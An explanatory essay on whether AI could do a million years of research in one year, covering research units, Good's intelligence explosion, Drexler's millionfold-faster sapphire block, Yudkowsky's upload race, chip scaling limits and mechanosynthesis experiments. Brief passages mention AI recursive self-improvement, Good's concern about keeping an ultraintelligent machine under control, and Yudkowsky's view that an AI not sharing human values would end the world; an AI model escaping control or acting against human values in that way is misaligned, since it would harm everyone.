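# Could AI do a million years of research in one year, and how much computing would it take?

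## What "a million years of research in a year" means

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that machines able to do research could get through a million years of it in one calendar year. They argue that electronic signals travel far faster than signals between nerve cells, and that trained programs, unlike scientists, can be copied. They also expect a feedback loop in which machines that research AI produce better machines, which then take over the research. Whether the conclusion is plausible depends heavily on what "a year of research" means, and people use the phrase for at least three different things.

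### Labour, thought and progress

A year of research can mean a researcher-year, the amount of work one human researcher does in a working year, whether people or AIs do it. A million researchers employed for a year supply a million researcher-years. One forecast of roughly this kind comes close to a million. A reader's comment on *AI Safety 101*, an introduction to the field on the forum LessWrong, quotes a prediction that copies of a hypothetical model called GPT-2030 would share what they learn and so fit 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning into a day. That comes to about 910,000 years in a year, reached by copies working in parallel, though these are years of learning rather than research.

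A serial year is a year of uninterrupted thought as one mind experiences it, and copies running in parallel cannot substitute for it. If a problem has a thousand steps, and each step takes a month of thought and depends on the answer to the one before, one person would need 83 years to solve it. A million people would need just as long, because only one of them could work at a time. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would finish in about 44 minutes, and would experience a million serial years in one calendar year.

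A year of progress can also be measured by results, as the advance a field made in a year at its earlier, human-driven pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) mean something like this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* when they write that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Taken literally, this implies a speedup of somewhere between ten and a few hundred times. That is far more than the doubling of progress that the AI company Anthropic has measured in its own work, but still thousands of times smaller than a millionfold speedup.

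Suppose a hypothetical field has a constant 10,000 researchers. Together they do 10,000 researcher-years of work each year, so a million researcher-years is a century of their work. If a million equally able people did all of that work in one year, the field would probably advance by less than a century, because many of them would duplicate one another's work and many more would be waiting for results that nobody had yet. A million years of progress at the field's original pace corresponds to ten billion researcher-years, 10,000 times as many.

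AI systems can also run without stopping. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while a calendar year has 8,766. About 23,000 copies of an AI system, each running nonstop and thinking ten times as fast as a person, would therefore supply a million researcher-years in a calendar year, provided that an hour of their thought was as good as an hour of a researcher's. No single copy would do more than ten years of sequential thinking, measured at human speed.

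### From Good's machine to automated AI research

The idea of this feedback loop goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

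The first step of Good's argument is hard to dispute, because a machine that is by definition better than anyone at every intellectual activity is also better at designing machines. But the argument does not establish how large each later step is or how long it takes. If each machine improved on its predecessor by half as much as that predecessor had improved on the one before, the total improvement would be no more than twice the first, even over endless redesigns. In 1962, B. V. Bowden told British television viewers that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. He gave no derivation for the doubling. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent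 machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good's paper also uses the figure of a million, for the speed of computer components. He expected them to reach a pulse rate about a million times the brain's, but he did not conclude that computers would think a million times faster. By his figures, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, which work at the same time. A machine that processed them one after another, at one pulse each, would run some five thousand times slower than the brain, even ignoring the thousands of synapses on each neuron. Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with vast numbers of parts active at once. He was not certain, because neurons are unreliable, and part of the brain's activity may be redundancy that a machine with reliable parts could do without.

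In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) imagined a brainlike device that would think roughly a million times faster than a person. He also expected many areas of technology to stop advancing once they reached the limits set by natural law. If he was right, there may not be a million years of progress to make in those areas.

*Total Nano Domination* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes researchers who think faster than humans and use that speed to make themselves faster still. They are uploads, working simulations of particular human brains, and they run on nanocomputers, proposed computers with nanometre-scale parts built to atomic precision. They start at 10,000 times human speed, so an hour outside gives them about a year, which they use to upgrade themselves to 100,000 times human speed. The next hour gives them roughly ten more years, and they reach a million times human speed. From then on,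 each calendar year would give them a million serial years. Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, meant the story to show how unstable a technological race becomes once the contestants can speed up their own research, and he said he did not believe the scenario.

AI companies plan to automate their own research, starting with models that run on ordinary chips, without needing uploads or nanocomputers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. This is close to what Good expected before ultraintelligence, with people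 and machines doing their best work in close partnership. In November, agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to OpenAI figures reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026).

The companies call where this leads recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. People disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "we are not there yet". The philosopher Toby Ord uses it far more loosely in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where it includes cases in which people still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out.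 By his definition, it is already happening.

Even the stricter version may not be far off. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he sees a more than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI acknowledges, in a passage Fortune (2026) quoted, that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Neither milestone would by itself deliver a million years of research in a year, since a model that trained its successor without help might still take months to do it.

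### Units and terms

The systems that the companies hope to turn into researchers are mostly large language models. A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers. Developers train it by having computers adjust those numbers repeatedly until the model does well on examples and practice tasks. Running the finished model is called inference. Each human researcher takes twenty-odd years to educate, but a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as the available chips allow.

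Models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that average perhaps three quarters of an English word. A model that reasons before it answers usually does so by writing tokens to itself. The number of tokens one copy produces per second is therefore a guide to how fast it thinks, and the total from all copies is a guide to how much work they do. Both guides are rough, because one model may need ten times as many tokens as another to reach the same answer, and some reasoning never appears as tokens.

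Engineers measure the computing behind each token in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Chips are rated in FLOP per second, and training runs are measured by their total FLOP. These totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A millionfold increase is six orders of magnitude.

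Raw FLOP understate what developers gain over time, because better algorithms get the same result from less arithmetic. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on AI hardware rises about 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third as much computing for the same result. Multiplying these factors gives 11.25, which they round down to ten. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that the true rate could be well above or below this.

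If the trend lasted another decade, effective compute would grow ten-billionfold, and for every AI instance that can run today there could be more instances than there are people. Genewein and colleagues also calculate that if spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still make a fixed job at least four times cheaper each year. A task that needs a billion dollars of computing now would need a little under a thousand dollars' worth in ten years. With that millionfold fall in price, the same money could run a million times as many copies of today's systems, but no single copy would run a million times faster as a result.

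### What the claim depends on

Whichever sense is meant, whether AI could do a million years of research in a year depends on how fast one AI can think, how many copies can run at once, how much progress their work produces, and how quickly that progress leads to better machines.

The total labour of AI systems depends on both their speed and their number. Ord, following several earlier models, treats it as the compute devoted to research multiplied by how efficiently the systems use that compute. A few fast minds and many slow ones can supply the same number of researcher-years, but only the speed of each mind helps with the thousand-step problem.

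Not all of this labour turns into progress. Economists who study research describe a parallel penalty, the loss that occurs when many researchers work at once, because they duplicate work and must wait for one another. They also find that new ideas get harder to come by as a field uses up the easy ones. In AI, compute may be a bottleneck too, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments and training models. If all the chips are busy, more thinking does not get the tests done sooner. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much capability even an increase in effective compute produces. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth a year produces one step a year, and progress stays steady instead of exploding.

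But counting researcher-years leaves out gains in the researchers' ability, which Good cared about most. Efficiency gains give more researchers of the same quality, so Ord calls the growth in models built on efficiency a labour explosion. He separates it from an intelligence explosion, in which the researchers themselves become more capable. A more capable researcher might find in an afternoon something that no number of less capable ones would ever find. This is a reason to treat researcher-years as a measure of effort rather than results.

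The loop's generation time is how long it takes to get from one AI system, through research and training, to the improved system that replaces it. If each turn of the loop doubles the pace of research, reaching a millionfold pace takes twenty turns, and completing them in a year means finishing one about every 18 days. With a generation time of three months, there would be four turns in the year, and each would have to multiply the pace by about 32. Ord argues that generation time, which most earlier models left out, strongly affects whether progress merely speeds up or runs away.

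## Drexler's millionfold-faster machine

The best-known argument that a machine could think a million times faster than a person is in chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation*, which K. Eric Drexler wrote to promote nanotechnology. He used the word to mean building things by putting individual atoms and molecules in chosen places, which would be done by proposed molecular machines he called assemblers. Nobody has built an assembler, but part of chapter 5 considers what computers could do if assemblers existed.

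### From nerve signals to a factor of a million

Drexler compared the response times and signal speeds of brains and electronics. A synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another, takes about a thousandth of a second to respond, while experimental electronic switches of the time responded a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. A brainlike device would need both switches and wires, so the smaller advantage would limit its speed, and Drexler therefore estimated that it would run a million times faster than a brain.

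Drexler admitted that the estimate was crude. Unlike a switch, a synapse changes with use, and those changes are how a brain learns. So he imagined giving each artificial synapse its own mechanical nanocomputer and assemblers, which would rebuild the connection as its activity changed. With the right programming, he thought, the whole device would behave almost exactly like a brain. He expected the equivalent of a brain's circuitry to fit in less than a cubic centimetre. Signals would then travel shorter distances, which raised his estimate to more than ten million times human speed. He settled on a million as a conservative figure because a faster machine might overheat.

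The argument depends on the device being small. In a brain sped up a million times, a step that normally takes a thousandth of a second would take a billionth, and light travels only 30 centimetres in that time. Light takes 33 billionths of a second to cross a machine ten metres wide. If the far ends of that machine had to exchange signals as often as distant parts of a brain do, it could run at most about 30,000 times faster than a brain, however quick its switches were.

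### The sapphire block

Drexler described the conservative version as a sapphire block about as big as a coffee mug, with circuits on the walls of the many cooling channels that run through it. Cables supply it with 15 megawatts of electricity. A pipe as wide as the block forces three tons of water through the channels every minute, and the water comes out boiling hot. Every ten seconds, the block does as much design work as an engineer working eight hours a day does in a year.

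Drexler's arithmetic holds up. Ten seconds at a million times human speed is ten million seconds of thought, or 2,778 hours, which is close to the 2,920 hours an engineer would work in a year of eight-hour days with no days off. A calendar year has about 31.6 million seconds, so one block would do about 3.2 million engineer-years of work in that time, or 4.4 million at the more usual 2,000 working hours a year. Both totals exceed a million because the block would work without a break through the million serial years it experiences.

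Ten seconds at 15 megawatts is 150 megajoules, or about 42 kilowatt-hours. Drexler valued that at roughly a dollar, which implies a price of 2.4 cents a kilowatt-hour, low even for 1986. A higher price would barely weaken his argument, since even at 24 cents the electricity for a year of an engineer's work would cost ten dollars.

Drexler got the 15 megawatts by assuming that a device a million times faster than a brain would give off a million times as much heat, starting from 15 watts for the brain. He did not calculate it from a circuit design. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it would use about 58 kilowatt-hours over the engineer's 2,920 hours, slightly more than the block would use for the same work. Drexler therefore assumed that engineers could match the brain's energy efficiency in circuits that run a million times faster. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, falls well short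 of this. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post about AI hardware, puts both the chip and the brain at around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but the chip draws 700 watts. A million of these chips would need 700 megawatts, nearly 50 times as much as the block.

The laws of physics allow a much more efficient machine. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. At that limit, the block could erase about 5 × 10²⁷ bits a second with 15 megawatts. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, the block has to do 10²¹, so it could erase five million bits for every operation. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. The lower end would allow a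 hundred times more erasures per operation.

Cooling is a tighter constraint. Three metric tons of water a minute can carry away 15 megawatts if the water warms by about 72°C, so water that entered at 28°C would leave at boiling point, as Drexler described. In a pipe eight centimetres wide, it would have to flow at about ten metres a second. That speed is fast but plausible in an open pipe, but forcing the water through a honeycomb of fine channels would take far more pressure. Drexler later designed a cooling system that branches like blood vessels. *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies*, a table comparing cooling methods, rates it at 10 kilowatts per square centimetre. The mug-sized block has an outer surface of about 300 square centimetres, so at that rating it could shed about 3 megawatts. Its designers would have to slow it to 200,000 times human speed or split it into smaller pieces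 and accept longer signal paths between them.

Drexler also considered running more minds at a lower speed. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's point that if one human-level mind fits in a metal skull, ten thousand cooperating minds fit in a building. Drexler added that a large power plant could run each of them at ten thousand times human speed. At 15 watts for each mind at normal speed, this comes to 1.5 gigawatts, which is the output of a large plant. The building would supply a hundred times as much labour as the sapphire block, over 300 million engineer-years in a calendar year by Drexler's count. But each of its minds would experience only 10,000 serial years, so the sapphire block would be a hundred times faster on the thousand-step problem.

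### Computers made of rods

*Engines of Creation* is a popular book and contains few calculations. Drexler did the detailed work in his doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and in the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). His thesis adviser was Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, who had written the foreword to *Engines of Creation*.

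The computers in *Nanosystems* are mechanical. Freitas describes their logic in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999). Two rods, each about a nanometre wide and carrying small knobs, cross at right angles. The first rod's position determines whether its knob blocks the second rod or lets it slide. If a rod's position stands for a 0 or a 1, this blocking can form a logic gate, and gates of a single suitable type are enough to build any logical function. Drexler's example processor has a million gates and ten thousand registers, which store bits, in a cube 400 nanometres on a side. It would perform about a billion operations a second and use 60 billionths of a watt. Moving atoms is slower than moving electrons, and Freitas thought electronic devices might switch a thousand to ten thousand times faster. But mechanical parts are easier to model, so engineers can predict more confidently what such a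 machine would do.

*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) quotes the headline figures for larger machines from a list at the start of *Nanosystems*. Drexler thought it physically possible and practical to build computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt, and to cool a cubic centimetre of machinery that gives off 100 kilowatts. Multiplying the two gives 10²¹ instructions a second in a cubic centimetre, the same as the 10¹⁵ MIPS (millions of instructions per second) that he listed separately for a compact parallel computer. If an instruction is roughly equivalent to a FLOP, that is as much computing as a million brains do. The machine would use 1/150 as much power as the sapphire block.

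The example processor gives a similar result. A hundred kilowatts would run about 1.7 trillion of them, which would fill only a tenth of the cubic centimetre. If they filled the whole cubic centimetre, they would give off about a megawatt, ten times what Drexler's system could remove, so most of the space has to go to cooling and other equipment. This is close to the intelligent machines Minsky had imagined in his foreword, made of trillions of microscopic processors working in parallel.

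Freitas gives the loss in each gate as about 0.013 × 10⁻²¹ joules per cycle, roughly two hundred times less than Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The limit doesn't apply to these gates, because a rod that slides back the way it came erases nothing. Resetting a register does erase a bit, and if the processor reset all ten thousand of its registers every cycle, the resets would account for about half of its 60 nanowatts. Erasing less would therefore save energy, and *Nanomedicine, Volume I* reports an estimate by Ralph Merkle that nearly reversible operations could cut the energy for each instruction at least a hundredfold. Mechanical logic suits this approach, and a later design in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018), which replaces sliding rods with hinged parts, also lends itself to reversible gates.

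These figures are calculations for machines that nobody has built. Rintamaki, who is sympathetic to Drexler's programme, thought the mathematics in *Nanosystems* worked well enough to be interesting even if real devices turned out slower or weaker, but found only a handful of published experiments that bear on it.

Even if the figures are right, a machine with a million brains' worth of computing might not be able to run one brain a million times faster. The example processor goes through about a billion cycles a second. At a million times human speed, that leaves one cycle for each thousandth of a second of brain activity, and no ordinary program could update a synapse in a single cycle. If the update took a hundred cycles, the simulated brain could run at most ten thousand times faster than a real one. Mechanical signals also limit the speed, because they travel at about the speed of sound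 in diamond, some 10,000 metres a second, and take a millionth of a second to cross a centimetre. A simulation that relied on them for long-distance connections could run only about a thousand times faster than a brain, so the processors would need electronic or optical links. Drexler's 1986 device avoided most of these problems because its signals were electronic and its mechanical computers only adjusted the connections.

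### Two hours among the uploads

In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the world already has mature nanotechnology and several countries are racing to make the first working uploads. One team succeeds a day before the others. Its uploads have problems, but they are sane enough to start fixing themselves, while its rivals' uploads still have seizures and memory faults that keep them from doing research.

Yudkowsky gave the time that passes for the uploads in round numbers. More exactly, and with 2,000 working hours to a researcher-year, each upload gets through the following:

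| Clock time | Speed relative to a human | Serial years in the hour | Researcher-years in the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 10,000 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Second hour | 100,000 | 11.4 | 50 |
| Each later hour | 1,000,000 | 114 | 500 |

After two hours, each upload has had about twelve and a half years to think. The uploads then begin to work on their own intelligence.

Each tenfold gain in speed takes an hour by the clock, but the uploads need ten times as much thinking for the second as for the first, so the story allows for improvements getting harder. Yudkowsky did not derive either figure, though. If the second gain had needed a hundred times as much thought as the first, it would have taken ten hours, and a third gain, needing a hundred times as much thought again, would have taken more than four days.

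It is also unclear what the uploads would change to speed up. In a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and about a megawatt of electricity could run enough uploads to outnumber a group of human researchers. By the *Nanosystems* figures, a megawatt can power 10²² instructions a second. If simulating one brain at human speed takes 10¹⁵, this is enough for ten million uploads at human speed, a thousand at ten thousand times human speed, or ten at a million times. To think faster without reducing their numbers, the uploads would have to find more power, better hardware or a way to simulate a brain with less computation.

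In another version of the story, all the groups already run uploads at ten thousand times human speed, and one group discovers how to make its uploads think 50% faster, fifty minutes before anyone else. At the old speed, fifty minutes is 347 days of thought. The improvement adds almost another half-year, which the group can use to look for further improvements. But Yudkowsky also described how a short lead could be worth little. If people worked out how to make uploads before they had nanocomputers, the first uploads might run at a hundredth of human speed.

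Yudkowsky did not believe in this future and called it a wrong turn. He thought somebody with nanocomputers that powerful would instead use brute force to create an AI that did not share human values, and that the world would end soon afterwards.

### Signal speed and thinking speed

Drexler's factor of a million compares the parts of a brain with the parts of a machine. How fast the machine thinks also depends on how many steps it has to take one after another:

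speedup = (steps the brain needs × time per brain step) ÷ (steps the machine needs × time per machine step)

If a brain's step takes a thousandth of a second and a machine's takes a billionth, the machine is a million times faster only if both need the same number of steps. Drexler could assume this because he was imagining a copy of the brain's structure, with a switch for every synapse. An AI program on ordinary chips has a different structure, so it may need a very different number of steps.

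A computer can send signals much faster than a brain and still take longer to solve a problem. According to a comment on the post about clock speeds, chess programs running on home computers in 1997 needed vastly more time per move to match the best human players. Signals in those computers travelled about a million times faster than signals in a human brain. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov that year, needed a supercomputer to match him at normal playing speed. The speed difference between computers and people also depends on the task. Another commenter estimated that computers multiply large whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, while a language model writes only about twenty times faster than a quick typist.

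*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calculates how long the steps inside a language model take. The clock in Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching data from the chip's nearest shared memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next level 200 to 350. A language model's main operation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and a multiplication big enough to use the chip well takes at least 100 millionths of a second. A model with a hundred layers needs about two hundred of these in sequence for each token, which takes 20 thousandths of a second. That makes 50 tokens a second, or about 28 million clock ticks per token. The chip can write many answers in parallel in the same time, but this doesn't make any single answer finish sooner.

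A twentyfold advantage in writing speed is meaningful even if the model sometimes writes worse, so the post goes too far in concluding that the models of the day did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. Hardware built for speed has also shortened the delay since then. But the calculation shows that nobody can infer a model's thinking speed from its chip's clock speed alone.

In the comments, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that a millionfold speedup was possible in principle with the manufacturing methods of 2024. Ordinary chips reuse the same arithmetic circuits for different parts of the model. The engineer proposed giving every connection in the model its own circuit, so that a whole layer could be calculated almost at once. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. The engineer said nobody would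 build it, because the same silicon and electricity would earn far more if divided among slower systems.

A reply objected that signals would have too far to travel. A brain-sized network might have 10¹⁵ connections, and at the H100's density their circuits would cover about two square kilometres. A signal moving at the speed of light could cross a chip that size about 300,000 times a second, so a brain simulation that needed one crossing per step would run only 300 times faster than a brain. The engineer answered that designers would divide the circuits among thousands of chips connected by optical fibre, and estimated the total length of fibre at one metre. That estimate is too low for a network of this size, because two square kilometres of chips, stacked a millimetre apart, would fill a cube more than twelve metres wide. Drexler's machine avoids this limit only because its parts are small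 enough for the whole brain to fit in a mug.

A faster mind is not necessarily a better one. Drexler assumed that his block would keep doing productive engineering work for as long as it had power. He gave no evidence that any mind, copied or artificial, could work for thousands of subjective years without running out of ideas, getting stuck or repeating its own mistakes. At a million times human speed, each hour the block spent waiting for an experimental result would also feel like 114 years, though Drexler expected the need for experiments to slow AI engineers less than people might think.

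## Why nanocomputers and AI are harder to build than scaling suggests

The computers in *Nanosystems* are powerful because they are small. If engineers shrink every part of a machine to a hundredth of its length, a million copies fit in the space of the original. Each copy also works a hundred times faster if its parts still move at the same speed in metres per second, because they have a hundredth of the distance to cover. The same volume therefore does a hundred million times as much work in the same time. In general, dividing all lengths by s multiplies the number of parts in a given volume by s³, the pace of each part by s, and the total work by s⁴.

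The argument has a good record. In a review for the research organisation MITRE, Opiteck, Goldhaber-Gordon and Ellenbogen (1996) expected electronic nanocomputers to be up to 10,000 times denser than the smallest microcomputers of the day. Intel's Pentium Pro, a leading chip at the time, had 5.5 million transistors on about two square centimetres. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion on about eight, some 3,500 times as many for the same area, and its makers needed no assemblers. In *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, published in MIT Technology Review, an advocate of molecular manufacturing wanted miniaturisation to continue "right down to molecular-sized switches and wires".

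The s⁴ rule describes a machine that already works. It leaves out heat, wiring, faults, programs and the people who have to design everything.

### What smaller chips have cost

By the same arithmetic, shrinking mechanical parts should create a heat problem. If a part is made s times smaller but keeps the same stress and speed, it uses s² times less power. But s³ times as many parts fit in the same space, so each cubic centimetre gives off s times as much heat. Chips avoided this problem for decades because engineers lowered the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors. By about 2005, they could not lower it much further without transistors leaking too much current. In 2004, Intel sold a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 GHz. Nvidia's A100, made sixteen years later with far smaller transistors, runs at little more than a third of that speed.

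Wires do not speed up as they shrink either. A wire with half the width and half the thickness has four times the resistance per millimetre. If it is also half as long, a signal takes about the same time to cross it as before, although the switches at each end have become faster. A wire that still has to cross the whole chip becomes slower. Designers can make the long wires thicker or add amplifiers along them, but both use space and power.

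Since the mid-2000s, then, smaller transistors have mostly let chips do more things at once, which adds many researcher-years but few serial years.

Progress in chips has also taken a growing number of researchers. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gave them an effective number of researchers. Chip density doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Output per researcher fell by about 7% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

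A millionfold gain takes twenty doublings. If the trend held for another forty years, the last doubling would need about thirteen times as many researchers as the first. The estimate is imperfect, because chip firms also spend research money on goals other than density, such as lower power use. Still, the steady progress that people extrapolate from depended on a rapidly growing research industry, and growth models of AI progress have to allow for the same diminishing returns.

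### Faults that nobody sees

Yudkowsky made a narrower complaint about *Nanosystems* in 2008. As far as he could tell, Drexler's assumptions were suitably cautious except on debugging. Drexler assumed that when a part fails, it fails immediately, visibly, and without damaging anything else.

That assumption matters a lot in a machine with trillions of parts. Freitas estimates that a well-designed molecular machine of one cubic micrometre could have a yearly failure rate as low as several percent, mainly because of background radiation. If that rate is 3% and failure rates are proportional to volume, one of Drexler's example processors, which is much smaller than a cubic micrometre, would last about 500 years on average. His compact parallel computer could run about 1.7 trillion of them, so about a hundred would fail every second.

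If the computer can detect the failures, they are a minor problem, because it would lose 0.2% of its processors in a year and could route work around them. But if one in a thousand broken processors keeps sending plausible wrong answers, a new source of errors appears every ten seconds, and other processors use those answers in their own work.

*Neutrons and nanotech*, a message in an old online discussion of radiation damage, suggested that engineers might have to remove all single points of failure before they could debug nanomachines at all. A reply, *Re: Neutrons and nanotech*, noted that Drexler himself regarded redundancy as a requirement. For example, a designer can run each calculation on three processors and accept the majority answer, which takes three times the parts and power. This catches random damage but not design mistakes, because all three processors share them.

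In one assembler design, Freitas and Merkle avoid the problem by discarding the whole assembler after a single error. They acknowledge that this works only while errors are rare, and that larger machines would need to detect and correct them. They also want even the earliest assemblers to copy themselves successfully at least 99% of the time. They prefer many separate units to one factory because a broken unit is easier to isolate than a fault inside a factory.

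Yudkowsky compared nanotechnology with software. Programmers control every bit in a computer, at least in principle, and they can copy a finished program for almost nothing. Yet it still takes millions of programmers to make the bits do what people want. Even if nanotechnology made manufacturing free, people would still have to engineer the products. The comparison fits Drexler's computer a little less well, because it repeats one processor of a million gates, as memory chips repeat one simple cell. But someone would still have to design the network that joins the processors and write programs that keep a trillion processors doing useful work.

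### A factory that makes 99% of itself

Nobody could afford to build trillions of processors one at a time, so Drexler's plans depend on machines that make more machines. Yudkowsky pointed out that self-replication comes in degrees. A factory might make 25%, 90% or even 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip from outside.

The last 1% greatly affects how fast such factories can multiply. A factory that copied itself completely every hour would become nearly 17 million factories in a day. If every copy needed a chip that only outside suppliers could make, and they delivered a hundred chips a day, only a hundred factories could be added each day. Going from 90% to 99% would make each copy cheaper, but the number of factories would still grow only as fast as the supply of chips. If the missing part were something cheap, like a screw, a stockpile would postpone the problem.

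Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, notes that a semiconductor plant doesn't make complete semiconductor plants, and argues that a molecular factory need not copy itself to be useful. That is true of a factory that makes medicines or materials, but less true of one that has to fill a room with nanocomputers in a few days. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, designed a factory made of many small fabricators, including its power supply, joints and tolerance of radiation damage, and concluded that it should be able to duplicate itself, but it has not been built.

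Yudkowsky thought partial replication could make the arrival of nanotechnology safer. If several countries are racing, and each uses machines to build a gradually larger share of its machines, there may never be a time when one country has self-replication and the rest have nothing.

### Building with single atoms

Early plans for such factories centred on "diamondoid" machines. Chemists use the word for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but advocates of nanotechnology use it for almost any strong, stiff material. Mechanosynthesis, the proposed way of building these machines, requires stiff parts so that a tool can hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot and force a chemical bond to form there. Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to develop the technique. They hoped to assemble complex structures with many tools in parallel by 2023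 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

Most of the collaboration's published work was theory and simulation, and some of it was discouraging. In one set of simulations, a tool tipped with germanium was supposed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. It failed in four runs out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. Two loaded tools could also fuse if they touched. In a later simulation by the group, the germanium tool succeeded every time, but this mainly showed how much the result depended on the simulation method.

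The collaboration's one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, began work on diamond in 2008. After ten months it had a few poor images of the surface. Diamond is so hard that a damaged microscope tip is difficult to repair on it, so the team moved to silicon, where it operated an atomic switch by mechanical force alone. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet assembled even a basic three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe.

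The chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody would ever build a molecular assembler. He thought a mechanical tool would be too fat to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction and too sticky to release the ones it carried. Drexler replied that his tools would only need to position a single bonded group, and the reaction would then proceed by ordinary chemistry.

Recent experiments by CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose papers include Freitas and Merkle as co-authors, favour Drexler on this point. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. CBN inverted this by moving a flat silicon chip over a surface dotted with upright molecules, each serving as both probe and tool. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used molecules that carried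 two carbon atoms on a germanium atom. They lowered the chip in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonded to it. When they pulled the chip away, the bond to the germanium usually broke and the carbon stayed on the chip.

The method worked in 327 of 351 attempts. The team placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X, and added second pairs on top of first ones to make chains of four atoms. Its most complicated sequence built two such chains side by side in four steps, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. At those rates, all four steps would succeed in about 70% of attempts.

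In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon, where it was much less predictable. It left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 trials and often pulled out a silicon atom instead, so the team could plan sequences of only about five steps. They then redesigned the tool, shortening its legs and replacing the germanium with carbon. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, 63 at 4 degrees above absolute zero and 100 at 77 degrees above it. With only 163 trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 2%. But the team could also find and remove a stray atom left by a mistake, a simple form of error correction.

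Advocates have given these results great weight. *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, on the website of the CBN scientist Damian Allis, presents them as settling a question of feasibility. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for supporters of cryonics (preserving bodies in the hope of reviving them), reasonably concludes that in these limited systems the finger problems Smalley raised were design problems, not laws of nature. It also acknowledges that the tools work one step at a time, change as they are used and can so far perform only a few reactions.

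Current experiments are very far from building a nanocomputer. If one of Drexler's example processors were solid diamond, it would contain about 11 billion atoms, and placing them two at a time would take more than five billion steps. For 99% of such processors to be perfect without any correction, no more than about one step in 500 billion could fail. In CBN's carbon experiments, one step in fifteen failed. At a minute per step, a single tool would need about 10,000 years to finish one processor.

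A minute per step is a realistic pace for today's automated microscopes. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an AI system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb on a copper surface, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). This took 25 hours and about 900 moves, and people occasionally had to repair the microscope's tip. MIT News (2026) reported a far quicker method, in which researchers used an electron beam to move tens of thousands of atoms inside a material within minutes, at room temperature. But rearranging atoms in an existing material is still some way from assembling gears and rods.

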